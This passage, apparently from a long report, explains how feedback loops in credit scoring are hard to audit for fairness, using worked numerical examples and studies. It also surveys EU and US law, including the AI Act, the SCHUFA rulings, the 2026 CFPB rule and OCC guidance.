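Natural experiments can also provide some of the missing evidence. The lower scores of narrowly approved applicants in Paraguay suggest that the bank was already lending to people below the borrower's break-even rate. But some of these applicants benefited from their loans, so a model that tracks only scores could misclassify a useful loan as harmful.

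In American mortgages, by contrast, about 93% of the borrowers just below the usual cutoff in Blattner and Nelson's study avoided default for two years. If that counts as repaying, lending to more people like them would raise their average score unless a default lowered a score by more than 13 times as much as repayment raised it. At Monedo, the small-loan company, 66% of the applicants it approved at random fell three months behind. Lending to every applicant there would lower the average score unless repaying raised a score by nearly twice as much as falling behind lowered it.

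## Why are these systems hard to audit for fairness?

An auditor of a real lender can't choose how much a default lowers a score, as someone building a simulation can, and seldom has years to follow the borrowers. Most auditors therefore test data from one period and take the people and their records as given. A lender can pass such an audit while its decisions widen the gap between groups.

### A snapshot audit, step by step

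Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a card issuer's score is fair to two groups, A and B.

1. The auditor collects a year of applications, with each applicant's score and the issuer's decision.
2. For the approved applicants, the auditor checks who fell 90 days behind over the next two years.
3. The auditor adds each applicant's group. The scoring model doesn't use this information, but nobody can compare the groups without it.
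4. The auditor compares approval rates (demographic parity), error rates (equal opportunity or error-rate balance), and default rates at the same score (calibration).
5. The score fails if a gap exceeds a set tolerance, such as five percentage points, or is larger than chance would explain.

*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) points out that fairness comparisons between groups generally test a cutoff as well as a score. Suppose 80% of each group scores above 600, but only 60% of group A and 40% of group B score above 650. A card issuer with a cutoff of 600 satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, but with a cutoff of 650 it does not. If the issuer raised its cutoff in a recession, it could fail an audit it had passed a year earlier with the same model.

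Their alternative is to compare the errors in the predicted probabilities and see whether the larger errors fall mainly on one group. To allow for chance, they shuffle the group labels many times and check how often a gap at least as large appears. All four models they tried on American mortgage data failed this test. The test avoids the cutoff problem, but the data show whether lenders approved each application, not whether the borrower repaid. Errors are therefore measured against the lender's decision, so a model that perfectly predicted unfair decisions would have none.

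### Defaults that the score helped cause

Step 2 treats a default as a fact about the borrower. Suppose 10% of each group would default if both were offered the same terms. The issuer's model wrongly forecasts 20% for group B, so the issuer charges that group more, and the higher prices raise its default rate to 20%.

The auditor finds that the forecasts were right for both groups, so the score passes the calibration test. It fails error-rate balance because people who repaid had worse scores in group B than in group A. But no imperfect score can pass both tests when default rates differ, so the auditor may blame the failure on a real difference in risk, even though in this case the difference exists only because of the score.

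Duarte and Fonseca's estimate suggests that a credit score's effect on defaults is much weaker in real lending, but an auditor can't tell from repayment data alone which defaults the score caused.

Audits of criminal risk scores have a similar weakness. The validation studies that Laufer describes check whether people with higher scores were rearrested more often after release. One study of a widely used tool, the LSI-R, followed 975 people in New Jersey for 12 months. People who are detained can lose their jobs and be separated from their families, and later assessments may count both as signs of risk. The outcome also depends partly on the authorities. Philadelphia's sentencing commission first counted rearrests, then switched to convictions after public opposition.

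### Applicants with no outcome

The auditor has no repayment outcomes for refused applicants, a problem called selective labels. In this example, 1,000 people from each group apply, and 90% of the approved borrowers repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 450 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 500 |
| Share of creditworthy people approved, if all those refused would have repaid | 720 of 920 (78%) | 450 of 950 (47%) |
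| The same share, if none of them would have repaid | 720 of 720 (100%) | 450 of 450 (100%) |

To test for equal opportunity, an auditor compares the share of creditworthy people approved in each group. That share lies between 78% and 100% in group A and between 47% and 100% in group B. The ranges overlap, so the data don't show which group's share is higher.

They do show what would have to be true for group B to be better served. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of refused applicants in each group who would have repaid. The lender serves the groups equally well when:

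720 / (720 + 200*a*) = 450 / (450 + 500*b*), and so *b* = *a* / 4

Group B is better served only if its refused applicants are less than a quarter as likely as group A's to be creditworthy. Many people would find that implausible, but the auditor would have to rely on judgment to rule it out.

The outcome test, a common shortcut, compares default rates among approved borrowers only. If one group's borrowers default less often, the lender probably held that group to a stricter standard. In this example, both groups default at 10%, so the lender seems to have treated them alike.

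The outcome test compares average default rates between groups, which can hide how a lender treated the borrowers who only just qualified. Suppose a lender accepts anyone in group A with at least an 80% chance of repaying, but requires 85% from group B. Half of its borrowers in group A have a 95% chance and half have an 82% chance, so 11.5% default. Its borrowers in group B all have an 87% chance, so 13% default. Group B's higher default rate suggests that the lender favored group B, even though it held that group to a stricter standard. In simulations, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) finds that the standard outcome test often makes this mistake and also indicates discrimination where there is none.

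Past discrimination can produce a model that favors the group it harmed. Suppose a loan officer asks about savings but doesn't record the answers, and requires $1,000 from applicants in group A and $5,000 from those in group B. Among approved borrowers with identical credit files, those from group B are then safer. If a model can distinguish the groups, perhaps by ZIP code, it will learn to treat group B as safer, and an auditor who tests it on the same borrowers will reach the same conclusion. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that in lending and hiring, the more biased the earlier decision-maker was in this way, the more the resulting model favors the disfavored group. This result concerns bias in who was approved, and the model may still work against the group if bias has affected what the records contain.

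### Small biases that add up

Laufer finds in simulations that a bias too small to detect in one assessment can become visible after several. A version of the urn model shows how. Suppose that at every assessment, people in group B are two percentage points more likely to get a high-risk label than people in group A with the same record. Each label then makes another more likely, as when someone adds one ball to the urn after each draw. The average gap at assessment *n*, in percentage points, is:

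2 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(*n* + 1))

The gap between the groups is 2 points at the first assessment, 3.9 at the fifth and 5 at the tenth. A study with 1,000 people in each group would probably miss the first gap, because two-point differences often arise by chance in samples of that size. At the tenth assessment, three of the five points come from labels already in people's records. An auditor who compares people with the same record will find only the original two-point gap.

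The average gap grows only if the bias recurs. If just the first assessment were biased, the gap would fall to 0.7 points at the second and stay there.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) studies gaps that one decision-maker inherits from another. In an example from an earlier version, an employer applies the same rule about criminal records to everyone, but equally qualified applicants still fare differently if police have discriminated.

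A proposed "iterated audit" would measure such effects by carrying the results of one round of decisions into the next. Suppose employers give first jobs to 20% of White applicants and 10% of equally able Black applicants. In the next round, employers hire 50% of people with experience and 10% of people without it, regardless of race, so they hire 18% of the White applicants and 14% of the Black applicants. A snapshot audit that compared identical résumés in the second round would find no discrimination.

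In a field experiment, Bohren and colleagues found that racial discrimination accumulated across rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more when workers were inexperienced, and the workers they discriminated against then lacked the experience that later employers rewarded. Something similar could happen in lending if lenders treat groups differently mainly when applicants have little credit history. The experiment covered only hiring, so it can't show whether lenders do this.

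### Who sees which part of the loop?

A bureau, a score developer, a lender and an employer may each pass an audit of its own work.

| Organization | What it can check | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Payments to all the lenders that report to it | Refusals, interest rates and income |
| Score developer | Whether scores predict default | What each lender did with the score |
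| Lender | Its own decisions, prices and repayments | How the people it refused would have repaid |
| Employer or landlord | Whom it accepted | Whether its refusals led to missed payments |

Suppose Marcus defaults on a 24% car loan that he would have repaid at 9%, and an employer then rejects him because of the default. The credit bureau checks that it recorded the default correctly. The score developer confirms that people with scores like his often default. The lender shows that it charged everyone with his score the same rate, and the employer shows that it rejects everyone with a similar report. All four can be right, but none of them has tested whether the loan's high rate caused the default.

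Researchers also find the data they need split between sources. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) required both the gender and the repayment outcomes of American mortgage borrowers. The data that lenders disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act include demographics but not repayment, while Freddie Mac's data include repayment but not demographics. Matching the two datasets produced 16,250 loans from 2018, of which 9,195 listed the borrower as male or female. The matched data still had no repayment outcomes for people whom lenders had refused.

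### Auditing without data on race

Many lenders don't know their applicants' race, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. According to a 2018 study by Zhang that Fang and colleagues cite, the method they choose can substantially change the estimated racial gap in mortgage prices.

When an auditor makes random mistakes in assigning people to groups, the measured gap in approval rates is smaller than the real one. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the auditor assigns 80% of each group correctly. The approval rate is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% for people labeled A and 56% for people labeled B, so the measured gap is 18 percentage points instead of 30.

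In practice, mistakes in inferring applicants' race probably aren't random. If an auditor relies on addresses, the Black applicants most likely to be misclassified are those in mostly White neighborhoods, whose incomes and credit files may be unusual. In Bakker and colleagues' data, relying on ZIP codes hid most of the miscalibration by race. An auditor who knows how often the method errs can calculate a range for the true gap, but the range may be too wide to be conclusive.

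### How much would the refused applicants have to differ?

An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants aren't too different from approved ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how much the default rates of the two groups can differ among people with the same recorded features. "Unobserved confounding" means that something missing from the data, such as savings, affected both the decision and the outcome.

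In the example with 1,000 applicants per group, 10% of approved borrowers default. Suppose the default rate among refused applicants would be somewhere between 10% and some maximum.

| Highest default rate among refused applicants | Creditworthy people approved, group A | Creditworthy people approved, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same as approved borrowers) | 80% | 50% |
| 30% (3 times as high) | 80–84% | 50–56% |
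| 50% (5 times) | 80–88% | 50–64% |
| 80% (8 times) | 80–95% | 50–82% |

The ranges don't overlap until the maximum reaches 7.75 times the rate for approved borrowers. The auditor can therefore report that group A is better served unless some refused applicants are at least that risky. Readers can judge how likely that is.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers built a credit score from the funded loans and compared its accuracy for applicants below and above the median income. The average squared error was 24% larger for the lower-income group (0.169, compared with 0.136 for the higher-income group).

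That gap holds as long as unfunded applicants are less than 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people who got loans. The margin isn't very reassuring, because at Monedo, the small-loan company in Spain, refused applicants seem to have been about twice as likely to fall behind as approved ones. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, though, since part of the difference at Monedo came from recorded features, which the Australian comparison holds fixed.

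The result also depends on the measure. The score ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for the others. The squared errors are surprisingly large. If 2% of borrowers default, a forecast of 2% for everyone has a squared error of only about 0.02. Either the score's forecasts were much too high or the researchers tested it on a sample with far more defaults. If the forecasts were too high, the gap in squared error may come more from the level of the forecasts in each group than from how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones.

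The assumption that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as borrowers is also weak. Some of them turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor made them a better one, and they may have been safer than the borrowers. The method also takes the observed defaults as given, so it can't detect a default that the loan's price caused.

The choice of assumption also affects individual applicants. The researchers built a second score that allowed unfunded applicants to be up to twice as risky. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to that score would change the decision on 10% of them.

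### Learning from lenient judges

Courts sometimes provide a better way to fill in missing outcomes, because judges differ in how many defendants they release. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and the misconduct rate among released defendants (the share who miss a hearing or get arrested again) is 24% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 27% for those who release 80%, and 30% for those who release 90%. Extending this trend suggests a rate of 33% for a judge who released everyone, which is an estimate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detained.

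In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this method on 595,186 cases and 268 bail judges in New York City. They estimated that 35% of White defendants and 44% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They then tested an algorithm that predicted misconduct without using race, and set its cutoff to release 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

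The algorithm recommended release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This disparity accounted for about three quarters of the 10.4-point difference in its overall release rates. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by the same economists, had attributed about two thirds of the racial gap in judges' own release decisions to unequal treatment of defendants with equal potential for misconduct.

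A snapshot audit of only released defendants would have found a gap of 6.7 points, so the missing outcomes mattered little here. They could matter much more in lending. New York's judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, while the Australian bank funded about a third of applications.

An equal-opportunity test might have missed the algorithm's racial disparity, because it compares only defendants who would not commit misconduct. In that group, the estimated gap in release recommendations was too small to distinguish from zero. Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the estimates imply that the algorithm recommended release for about 65% of White defendants and 49% of Black defendants.

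In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the economists traced such gaps to the information an algorithm uses. For an algorithm that adds up weighted inputs:

gap in scores = sum of (weight on each input × gap in that input between people with the same true outcome)

If Black defendants had 0.5 more prior convictions on average than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and each conviction added three points to a risk score, convictions would add 1.5 points to the gap between the two groups' average scores. In the New York data, nearly every input raised Black defendants' scores. A conventional algorithm's predicted risk was 2.5 percentage points higher for them than for White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An auditor could examine credit utilization in the same way, since it depends on limits that earlier lenders set.

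The method requires cases to be assigned to decision-makers at random or nearly so, and some of those decision-makers must accept almost everyone. Loan applicants usually choose their lender, and a lender that relies on software has no lenient loan officers to compare with strict ones. The trend across judges could also stop being linear beyond the most lenient judge. And because misconduct includes being arrested, biased policing would make Black defendants look riskier than they are, so the true gap could be larger than the estimate.

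### Cutoffs, random approvals and long studies

An auditor can measure how refusal affects people by comparing applicants just above and just below a lender's cutoff, as Azevedo and colleagues did in Paraguay. Repeating the comparison within each group would show whether refusal harms one group more than another.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a lender's cutoff isolates the effect of being refused by that lender only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. If other lenders use the same cutoff, the comparison measures the effect of being refused by all of them. It also doesn't measure the effect on people far below the cutoff, and it can't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid this lender.

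A lender can answer that last question by approving some refused applicants at random. In the worked example, suppose the lender uses a lottery to choose 100 of the 500 applicants it had refused in group B, approves them, and 40 repay. That repayment rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so between 150 and 250 of the 500 would have repaid. The lender had therefore approved between 64% and 75% of the creditworthy people in group B, a much narrower range than 47% to 100%.

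The lottery is expensive. If a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, the 100 extra loans, 60 of which default, lose as much as 200 repaid loans earn. The lender's regular loans to group B earn only as much as 250 repaid loans. Some of the 60 people who default may also end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. The lottery also shows only how people respond when one lender changes its decision, which may differ from how they would respond if every lender did.

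Both methods usually cover a few years at most. Following people for longer can reveal gaps that accumulate, such as those in Laufer's model. But even with long records, like the 12 years in Bakker and colleagues' study, researchers need something like the 14-day shopping rule to separate the effects of lenders' decisions from lasting differences between people. The results may also come too late, since a ten-year study of Classic FICO begun now would end long after the score's planned retirement from the mortgage market in 2028.

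### Simulating the loop in advance

Developers can use simulation to look for long-term unfairness before anyone uses a system. *FairSense* (2025), by Yining She, Biswas and colleagues, presents a tool for this. The developer describes the system, the population and how decisions might change people. The tool then simulates the feedback loop many times under different settings and estimates which settings most affect fairness.

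| | Loans | Opioid risk scores | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of settings | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Simulated histories | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Measure of unfairness | Gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | Gap in average risk scores between men and women | Uneven allocation of patrols among districts |
| Average change | Up 3.2 percentage points | From 0.3% to 2.9% | From 0.7% to 21.5% |
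| Most influential setting | The lender's goal (77% of the variation) | The type of model (97%) | The chance of discovering crime outside the targeted areas (69%) |

In the lending case, the approval gap grew by more than five percentage points on average in about 45% of the combinations, and by at least ten in about 17%. The gap grew less when the lender maximized profit than when it followed equal opportunity. The number of points a borrower lost by defaulting had little effect, which suggests that a developer doesn't need to estimate it very precisely.

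That advice holds only for the range the researchers tested, in which a default lowered a borrower's credit score by 16 to 40 points. Liu and colleagues had assumed a drop of 150 points. The measure also counts only growth in the gap, so a profit-maximizing lender that started with a large gap and kept it would look better than one whose small gap grew.

She and colleagues didn't check their simulations against real outcomes, and they say that testing every version of a system on real people would be ethically questionable. As partial support, they note that their results agree with earlier work by Liu and colleagues on lending and by Ensign and colleagues on policing. But She and colleagues drew on those same studies for their simulation rules, so the agreement is weak evidence that the rules are realistic.

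### How far is a refused applicant from approval?

A lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still leave one group's refused applicants much further from qualifying. Suppose the cutoff is a score of 650 and the lender refuses 30% of each group. If the refused applicants average 640 in group A and 600 in group B, those in group A need 10 more points on average and those in group B need 50. The usual fairness tests don't measure this difference, which could determine who gets a loan next year.

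Fang and colleagues propose measuring it as effort, the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a refused applicant approved. For a simple scoring model:

effort = (score needed − current score) ÷ points gained per unit of effort

The points gained per unit depend on the model's weights and on how hard the researchers assume each feature is to change. One version of the measure also counts knock-on effects, such as a higher income lowering the debt-to-income ratio. A lender has "effort parity" if the average is the same for refused applicants in each group.

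In the matched mortgage data, men and women had nearly identical credit scores (averaging 744 and 743), and about 93% of each group avoided default. Women reported lower incomes, averaging $88,000 compared with $131,000 for men. The researchers trained models that met the usual fairness tests, but the women these models rejected were further from approval than the rejected men. The size of this gap is uncertain because it varied a lot across the five runs. When the researchers penalized the gap during training, it shrank by more than half, with little loss of accuracy.

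The result depends heavily on the assumed difficulty of each change. For one rejected applicant with an income of $92,000, the method suggested five plans with almost equal estimated effort, all of which included finding a co-borrower. One plan also required about $7,000 more income and 14 more credit score points, while another required $99,000 more income and six more points, which few people would find equally hard.

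A smaller effort gap also doesn't always mean better access to credit. Suppose a lender refuses ten people who each need 50 more points to be approved. If it then refuses ten more who each need 10, the average falls from 50 to 30, even though twice as many people have been refused. Fang and colleagues think something like this may have happened in their own results, where the penalty may have led the model to reject some borrowers it would otherwise have approved.

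The study doesn't treat a gap between groups in the effort needed for approval as proof of unfairness, since one group's refused applicants may be further from approval because they are riskier. Its data covered only people who had received mortgages, so the "rejected" applicants were borrowers whom the model would have turned down. Testing whether effort predicts who eventually gets a loan would require following people whom lenders had refused, including those who never applied again.

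## What does the law require of scorers and lenders?

Most credit law deals with one decision, or one entry in a file, at a time. A regulator can check that a card issuer gave Denise a reason for refusing her and that her credit file was accurate, but seldom has to ask whether the refusal made the next one more likely. The European Union has a rule that names feedback loops, though it covers fewer of them than it might seem to. The United States has no such rule, and in 2026 its regulators narrowed several rules that could have applied to these loops indirectly.

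### The AI Act's clause on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", unless its purpose is to detect fraud. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) describes separate duties for "providers", companies that build or substantially change a scoring system, and "deployers", such as banks that only use one. Providers must manage risks, check data quality and document the system. Deployers must monitor it and arrange human oversight. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

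Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must design them to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops.

Suppose one lender's model adjusts its weights every night using the latest repayments. A second lender uses a fixed model, and its analysts train a replacement every January. Both models are trained only on repayments from people the lender approved, so both can keep misjudging a group the lender refuses. The clause clearly covers the first lender but probably not the second, because the second lender's model doesn't learn between releases.

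A formula can also be part of a loop without learning anything. If nobody ever updated the formula, Denise's low limit and low score would still keep reinforcing each other, but Article 15(4) wouldn't apply.

Article 10 partly fills the gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The second lender would presumably have to do this every January. But the examination could easily miss defaults caused by high interest rates.

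These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Scoring systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Neither the article nor the recital explaining it specifies whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. If retraining doesn't count, a lender could keep retraining an old model on its own past decisions without the new duties ever applying.

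Traditional scoring models may also fall outside the Act, because European Commission guidelines published in February 2025 exclude some established uses of logistic regression from its definition of AI.

The 2026 regulation also made it easier to test for bias by letting providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Deployers may run such tests but are not required to. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which could make it harder to study effects that build up over many years. Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, advises banks to start testing now, because fixing a biased model can take months.

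The Act is stricter about some policing software. It bans predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to the patrol software that Ensign and colleagues modeled, which predicts where crime will happen.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by automated means. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws with suitable safeguards. Credit bureaus could argue that the rule didn't apply to them, because they only supply a score and the lender makes the decision.

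The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case (C-634/21) concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA, which had supplied a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to.

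The ruling matters for feedback loops because it places duties on the organization whose score many lenders share. It isn't limited to loans, so it could also cover a landlord or phone company that relies heavily on a score. But it may not apply if every lender gives the score only moderate weight, even though an error in the score could still hurt a person's applications to all of them. The right to contest an automated decision concerns one person's result, so it doesn't require the bureau to find out whether low scores cause defaults.

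A phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). Supplying a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

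Under this ruling, a bureau might tell Denise that she would have qualified if she had used 30% of her available credit instead of 60%. She could then pay part of her bill before the statement date, which would weaken the loop for her. The bureau wouldn't have to tell her that her utilization is high because an earlier lender gave her a low limit.

A third ruling, issued on the same day as the first SCHUFA decision, limits how long a past insolvency can affect someone's credit. When a person is discharged from their remaining debts, Germany's public insolvency register shows this for six months, but SCHUFA kept the information for three years. The court ruled that credit bureaus can't keep it longer than the public register does.

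### Rights over an American credit file

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act give borrowers three main protections.

| Protection | What the law requires | What it doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal | The lender must give its specific main reasons or say how to request them, usually within 30 days of a completed application. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, plus inquiries if they mattered. | Whether earlier lenders' decisions produced those factors |
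| Disputes | The bureau must investigate for free, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify. | Accurate entries, and refusals or high prices that an error has already caused |
| Time limits | Bureaus must leave out most negative entries after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. | Harm during those years, and any new defaults it leads to |

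A refusal notice might tell Denise that her balances are too high for her credit limits. That reason is specific and accurate, but it leaves out that lenders set those limits. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the law already requires lenders that use AI to give specific and accurate reasons, and that regulators shouldn't accept a model's complexity as an excuse.

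The right to dispute errors can stop a false entry from affecting later scores. After a correction, the consumer can ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the report in the previous six months, or two years for employers. But those lenders and employers don't have to reconsider their decisions. Even if Marcus would have repaid a cheaper loan, he can't use this right to remove the default on his car loan, because he did default.

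Time limits on credit reporting do more to interrupt the feedback loop because they remove accurate entries as well as false ones. The limits don't apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more, so a bureau could legally include older defaults in a report for Denise's $300,000 mortgage. In practice, bureaus usually remove old entries regardless of the loan's size.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

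A lender that never looks at race can still refuse one racial group more often. Under disparate impact theory, this can be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. A plaintiff first has to show that a particular policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same need.

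Disparate impact theory matters for feedback loops because past decisions can create differences in apparently neutral data, such as credit limits. Better Markets argues that analyzing disparate impact is often the only way to detect discrimination through such data. But the theory is weaker when a score affects repayment, because lenders usually defend a score by showing that it predicts default, and any defaults the score helped cause will make that defense look stronger.

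The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rejected disparate-impact liability under ECOA in a rule it proposed in November 2025 and finalized on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The legal argument, as summarized by KPMG (2026), is that the law bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that this phrase doesn't refer to a policy's effects.

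Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts could disagree with the CFPB's narrower reading of ECOA. The text of the law hasn't changed, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that follow the CFPB's rules in good faith.

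Disparate-impact claims are still possible under some state laws and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court allowed them under that act in 2015. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at their college. A variable like this can create a feedback loop from one group of borrowers to another. If earlier students default because their loans were expensive, later students at the same college may have to pay more too.

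The CFPB's rule narrowed another protection that could weaken a loop, the ban on discouraging people from applying. Under the rule, the ban mainly concerns what lenders say and not, for example, where they advertise or open branches.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for groups that have had trouble getting credit. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the rule practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). These programs can also show lenders whether people repay when they would usually have been refused.

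### The bank regulator's guidance on AI

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stopped examining them for disparate impact. In November 2026, it issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examining how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. The title is a recent executive order's term for AI in general.

Under the framework, examiners should focus on what could happen if a system fails and how much it can do without human oversight, rather than on how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model used only inside the bank (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*).

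The framework seems to come closest to addressing feedback loops in its advice on data. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may consider new data created through a system's outputs and feedback. This could include repayment data that depend on the bank's earlier decisions. But the advice also lists prompts, logs and synthetic data, which suggests the OCC was thinking more about the data inside AI systems than about borrowers' credit files.

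The framework creates no new duties for banks, and the OCC says it doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Schroeder notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely anyway.

*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Better Markets criticized the guidance for not addressing the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also complains that the guidance omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

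The complaint about inconsistency seems fair. In Morrison Foerster's summary, banks don't need to define how much AI risk they will accept, yet their boards "may" do so. The complaint about refusals is legally weaker, because the framework doesn't change banks' existing duties, including the duty to give reasons for a refusal. But the framework gives examiners little help in checking whether those reasons are accurate.

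In April, the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on the risks of relying on models. The new version still covers conventional scoring models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can act on their own. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the old guidance was a poor fit for these systems, but that removing it without a replacement was risky. The November framework partly fills the gap left by that exclusion.

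### Would stricter rules make credit more expensive?

Banks argue that they already manage these risks. The American Bankers Association says banks have used AI responsibly for decades, and it wants any new federal AI law to override state requirements. Banks have also complained that examiners relied on flawed statistics to find disparate impact, for example by comparing them with much larger or longer-established competitors. Such findings could lead to expensive remedies and a referral to the Justice Department, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*.

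Lenders can pass on such costs to borrowers. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $500, 90% of borrowers repay, and the rest pay back nothing. Ignoring other expenses, the interest rate it needs to break even is:

interest rate = (1 + compliance cost ÷ loan amount) ÷ 0.9 − 1

With no compliance cost, the rate is 11.1%. If a yearly audit costs $500,000 and the lender makes a million loans, the audit costs 50 cents per loan and the rate rises to 11.2%. For a lender that makes only 10,000 loans, it costs $50 per loan and the rate rises to 22.2%. On a $12,000 loan, the same $50 would raise the rate only to 11.6%. The burden is therefore heaviest for small lenders and small loans, including those that people with thin files often start with.

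Strict rules could also delay better models. FinRegLab (2026), a research organization, says that machine learning can reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay. But more accurate models don't necessarily treat groups more equally. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. One measure was the disparate-impact ratio, a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's.

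| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With a fairness correction during training (adversarial debiasing) | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Another correction, which gives some past applications more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that narrowing the gap in approvals needn't make a model much less accurate. But the results come from one lender's past data and don't show what happened to interest rates or to the additional borrowers.

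Civil rights groups argue that looser rules also cause harm. A bill before the Senate in September 2026 would let financial firms test AI under exemptions from existing law. In a letter opposing that provision, Common Cause and others (2026) warned that it would allow firms to experiment on people without adequate safeguards. Supporters of stricter rules can also point out that wrongly refusing applicants already harms them, although the harm doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

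Whether a new legal duty is worth its cost depends partly on which borrowers pay for it. If a lender passes the cost of an audit on to borrowers who are already struggling, the higher payments could cause some of the defaults the audit was meant to find.

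## What can weaken a harmful loop, and at what cost?

A feedback loop depends on all its links, so lenders and regulators can weaken it by acting on any of them. Nearly every remedy disadvantages someone, often borrowers in much the same position as those it helps.

### Lending to people the model would refuse

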